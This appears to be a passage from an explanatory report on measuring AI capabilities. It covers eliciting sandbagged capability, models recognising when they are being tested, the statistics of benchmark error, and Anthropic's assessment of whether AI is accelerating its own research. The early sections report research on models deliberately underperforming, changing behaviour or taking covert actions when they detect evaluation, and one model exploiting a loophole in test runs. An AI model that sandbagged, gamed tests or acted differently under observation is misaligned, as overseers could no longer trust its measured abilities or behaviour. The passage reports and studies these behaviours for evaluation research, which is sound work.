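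Later research also found that training recovers hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls training on correct examples the most widely used method. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted models' internal activations instead. In eleven models trained to underperform, this recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about as much as training did. However, the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to underperform, which an evaluator may not know.

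Researchers had made all these models underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than one that developed the behaviour on its own. Their tests also had clear right answers, and both underperforming models in the main exercise were versions of the same Llama model. Training on one test did not reliably restore performance on another, so an evaluator needs at least one correct solution to the kind of task being tested. Such a solution may not exist for tasks that no person or model has yet completed.

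### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently under test only if it has some sign that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including programming sessions and ordinary chats. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone seemed to need the result for a real task.

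The models distinguished tests from real use with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 usually identified tasks from a small version of SWE-bench as tests when asked where they came from, but almost never did when asked about the motivation behind them.

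These results measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted or whether they act on the thought. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In one experimental training run studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

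Other models mention being tested much less. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models had rates below 5% in every condition. The figures come from different tests and scoring methods, so they aren't directly comparable. They also leave out models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use, with AUROCs above 0.7.

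Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. A more recent study of open models found that such thoughts had at most a small effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models changed their rate of complying with requests by more than 1% when they thought they were being observed. It also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

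Most of this research concerns safety, where a model has an obvious reason to behave well when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. There is much less evidence that current models deliberately score low on ability tests. Recognition could also raise a score, since a model that recognises a test may look for a loophole, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon runs. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

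### Why more scores of the same kind don't help

Suppose each recorded score is the sum of a model's ability, a systematic error b and a random error with standard deviation s. If an evaluator averages n such scores, the typical size of the error is

√(b² + s²/n)

With b = 10 and s = 5, one score is typically wrong by 11.2 points, and the average of 25 scores by 10.05. Averaging more scores can't bring the error below 10, but it makes the result look more certain. With 25 scores, the 95% interval shrinks from about 10 points on either side to about 2, and it almost certainly misses the model's true ability, which the interval around a single score has a fair chance of containing.

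Hiding some scores and predicting them, as most of the researchers in earlier sections did, wouldn't reveal the problem. If the hidden scores have the same systematic error as the others, a predictor that reproduces the error will look accurate. The evaluator can't rely on differences between models either. Those differences would be correct if b were the same for every model, but it varies because one developer's model has seen the questions, another developer tested 27 versions, and a third found a better prompt.

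Checking a sample of a model's answers by hand can reveal errors in the marking. Suppose engineers read a random 50 of a model's 500 answers on a programming benchmark, and find six correct fixes that the automatic tests had rejected and no wrong ones that had passed. The evaluator can then raise the score by 12 points, with a standard error of about five, using the same reasoning as the corrected estimator. This corrects for marking errors but not for contamination, because the engineers would also accept a fix that the model had memorised. Detecting contamination requires writing new problems and keeping them private, and finding abilities that the model doesn't show requires trying better prompts or further training.

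## Anthropic's combined assessment of AI research ability

Before it releases a model, Anthropic has to decide whether the model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. No benchmark measures this directly, so Anthropic combines scores on research tasks, the slope of a capability index, internal records, the judgement of its staff and tests by outsiders. It assessed six models this way between June and October 2026 and concluded that each was below its threshold.

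### Substitution and acceleration

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, gives two ways to cross it. One is substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating AI research. In practice, Anthropic looks at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

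That wording is demanding. The change must be sustained, so a single unusually good model wouldn't qualify, and it must be attributable to AI, which rules out a doubling that came from buying more chips. Writing twice as much code with Claude also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

To clear a model, Anthropic has to reject both substitution and acceleration. It rejects substitution mainly because employees who use the model every day don't find it close to replacing staff, especially senior staff. It rejects acceleration because neither the index nor Anthropic's internal measures show a doubling. The argument against acceleration holds only if the index tracks the right kind of progress, a doubling would already be visible in it, and Anthropic can separate AI's contribution from other causes.

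### Research tasks that models now pass

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't speed up research much. Passing them proves little, because real research also involves choosing problems and noticing when an approach has failed. Opus 5 beat the highest human thresholds on all but two tasks, so Anthropic no longer uses the results in its decision. The table shows some of the results, with Anthropic's estimate of the human effort each threshold represents.

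| Task | Threshold | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a small, heavily used program | 300 times (40 hours) | 431 times | 449 times |
| Speed up code that trains a language model | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) | 70 times | 69 times |
| The same, starting from optimised code | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) | 8 times | 14 times |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.5 | 5.7 |
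| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 85% | 81% |

The training-code task shows the most striking trend. Claude's speedup rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, according to Gaugr's summary of a June 2026 Anthropic article. That is a doubling about every 2.7 months.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The size of a speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and a developer that spends heavily on training has probably already removed most of the easy waste. METR tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people have long been optimising the same training code. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that human entrants gain about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing per model, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1% to 1.5%, and two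 older models made no real progress. Those gains are comparable to people's but far smaller than a 52-fold speedup.

### The level of an index, its slope and the cause

Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to internal benchmark results. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Both were above the trend line that Anthropic had fitted to its best models before Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated that the line rises about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

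Scoring above the past trend is different from improving at a faster rate. Suppose another developer's best model scores 150 in January and the past trend is one point a month. The table below gives invented scores for two cases, one where the developer makes a single jump in March and one where it doubles its pace from March onwards.

| Month | Old trend | Single jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
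| March | 152 | 158 | 152 |
| June | 155 | 161 | 158 |
| September | 158 | 164 | 164 |
| December | 161 | 167 | 170 |

The developer's September score is six points above the old trend in either case, so it can't show on its own whether the pace has doubled. In December the two cases differ by only three points, less than the uncertainty around Anthropic's published scores.

Even a clear doubling wouldn't show what caused it. Suppose the slope rises from 12 points a year to 24, but the developer has also bought far more computing power, which would have raised the slope to 18 by itself. AI assistance then accounts for the rise from 18 to 24, an acceleration of a third. AI could also double the pace of progress without changing the slope. If growth in computing power slowed so much that people alone would have managed only six points a year, doubling their pace would keep the slope at 12.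 It is unclear whether Anthropic would count that case, because its threshold refers to an acceleration.

Anthropic's recent scores show how hard the slope is to measure over a few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and gives its index score as 169.12 (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, scored 161.98. The table gives the slope between pairs of models, calculated from their scores and release dates.

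| From | To | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | 0.7 | 3 |
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | Opus 5.5 (22 September) | 7.8 | 27 |
| Opus 5 (24 July) | Opus 5.5 (22 September) | 7.0 | 43 |

These figures range from less than a quarter of the old slope of 13.6 to more than three times it. None is reliable. Anthropic refits the whole index for each report, so part of the gain may be a shift in the scale. Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released the same month, scored 167.93, also well above every score from the summer. That is consistent with either a shift in the scale or a real improvement across the new generation.

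Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research, despite the seven-point difference on the index. Most of the improvement could have been in other kinds of work, which would make the index a poor measure of research ability. The scale could also have moved, in which case the scores can't yet show whether the slope has changed.

### Work that Claude "leads"

The index doesn't measure who did the research, so Anthropic also tracks how much of it AI performs. In September it published a prototype R&D Automation Index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This second index grades work on a scale Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of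 a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. A model that overstated AI's part in the work would inflate every figure. If Anthropic also switched to a newer model with a different bias, the trend would be wrong. Having people rate a sample of the records, as the ADeLe team did to check GPT-4o, would help detect both problems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures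 from inside the company.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone. But the share of work that AI leads isn't a measure of speed. If different parts of a job speed up by different factors, and the parts have to follow one another, the overall speedup is

speedup = 1 / (share₁/factor₁ + share₂/factor₂ + ...)

Suppose the shares are shares of working time, and Claude makes the 26% it leads ten times as fast. Another 64% is collaborative work that becomes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% doesn't change. The total time falls to 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1, or about 55% of the original, which is a speedup of 1.8. Making Claude's 26% a thousand times as fast would raise the speedup only to 1.9, while making the collaborative work twice as fast would raise it to 2.2. Whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps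 with work that people still direct, which the automation index doesn't measure.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The law also explains why a very large speedup on some tasks can have a modest overall effect. If half the time needed to improve a model went into tasks like the training-code one, doing those tasks 52 times as fast would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.96.

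### Why the September assessment found no doubling

Anthropic reports in its summary for Opus 5.5 that it has observed no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress attributable to AI. The automation figures are consistent with this, because slower steps limit the overall pace and because research takes time to reach a released model. Claude led almost none of the work in February, and much of the work on a model released in September was probably finished before August. If AI-led research speeds up progress, most of the effect should appear in later models.

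This also means that a finding of no doubling describes the recent past. A company that waited for a doubling to last long enough to count as sustained would cross the threshold some time before it could confirm the crossing.

Anthropic's internal measures are meant to give earlier warning. They combine estimates of productivity with records of staff's AI use and output. In July they showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, but less than a doubling overall. Anthropic also saw no jump in internal use when Opus 5 arrived, and took this as evidence that the model was not a large advance on Mythos 5. This is reasonable evidence about one model, but a steady acceleration over several models wouldn't produce a jump at any of them.

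The few published figures are less reassuring than the conclusion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. People can easily overestimate such gains because they don't see how long the same work would have taken without the model. But the conclusion could still hold even if the estimate were accurate. If a fourfold gain applied to half of the research process, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.6. The gain would have to apply to two thirds of the process to double the pace.

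The same summary has some evidence about research judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step in a research session than the one a person took 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a narrower task than deciding which problem is worth months of work, but the result still makes it risky to assume that research judgement will keep limiting the pace.

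Anthropic publishes little more about its internal measures, for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check how it separates AI's contribution from that of computing power and human ideas, which is the most important part of the argument.

### The evidence against substitution

The case that Claude can't replace Anthropic's researchers is stronger, because the company observes Claude doing their work. Staff who use it on their own projects see failures that a fixed test would miss. In one experiment in the July card, an early version of Opus 5 tried twice to plan a 24-hour protein-design project, and neither attempt delivered the 30 designs required. One attempt produced nothing in its last eight hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, although Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten it on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests.

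Anthropic also reports testing Opus 5.5 on real engineering problems that its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, far below the 85% Anthropic would expect from a model that could substitute for the company's research staff. This test is much more relevant to whether a model could do that than a public benchmark is. However, the 85% threshold is a judgement, and a model could reach it by solving problems that engineers had already identified without being able to identify new ones.

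METR tested several of the models for Anthropic, including Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says METR's findings were consistent with its own each time. An outside organisation has less reason to favour a convenient answer, but "consistent with" can mean anything from strongly supporting Anthropic's findings to merely finding no evidence against them.

### Outside readings and Anthropic's doubts

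In response to the June article, Marcus argued in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. The speedup on training code fits that description. The later automation index covers research and development more broadly, but people still supervise all the work it counts as AI-led.

Todd took the possibility of acceleration more seriously in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but thought it was too early to tell after Mythos Preview appeared. The model was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training computation could have caused the jump. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have since scored above the old line too, so the jump was probably real. But a single jump would also put all three models above the line, as in the "single jump" column of the invented table, so Todd's explanation remains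 possible.

Naam found that AI agents at Google and OpenAI managed much shorter research tasks than the Epoch index implied. If the same is true at Anthropic, an index that rises more steeply could overstate how fast Claude is improving at research, and a flat one would be weak evidence that research ability had stalled.

Anthropic has become less confident too. In June, it wrote in its Mythos 5 card that the model's AI research abilities were on the expected trendline. In its August Risk Report, which covers all its models, it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. It gives two reasons in the Mythos 5.1 card: the most concrete task-based tests have saturated, and there are "early signs of potential acceleration". The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that AI is speeding up AI research, probably by less than a factor of two so far,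 though we can't tell from Anthropic's published data how close the factor is to two.

### What a learned predictor would have to show

Neither the Opus 5 card nor Anthropic's summaries of the later cards cites a learned predictor. The capability index is a fitted statistical model, but Anthropic uses it to summarise scores it has already measured. The automation index uses models to rate work that is already done.

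Anthropic would like to know before training a model whether it is likely to reach the threshold, and a predictor could help. The score on the internal engineering test would be a natural target. Suppose success on that test depends on the index in the same way as success on a public benchmark. If the score rose as slowly with the index as it does on WeirdML, going from 55.8% to 85% would take about 19 index points, or 16 months at 14 points a year. If it rose as quickly as on ARC-AGI, it would take seven points, or about six months. Anthropic would need results from several generations of models on the same test to know which is closer.

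Anthropic would then have to fit the predictor to older models and check its forecasts for newer ones, publishing each forecast before running the test. Checking it on randomly held-out models wouldn't be enough, because the new model would probably be stronger than all the models used to fit the predictor. A regression like those in the benchmark-prediction studies would tend to underestimate such a model, and could place it below the threshold when it was above.

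Forecasting acceleration would be harder still, because no past model has crossed the threshold, so a predictor would have no examples to learn from. Anthropic could get better data by choosing at random which research projects could use the newest model and which had to use an older one. The difference in completion times would measure how much the newest model contributes. The experiment would take some research time, and the company would still have to work out how faster projects affect the overall pace of progress. But it would separate AI's contribution from the effect of more computing power, which a steeper index can't do.
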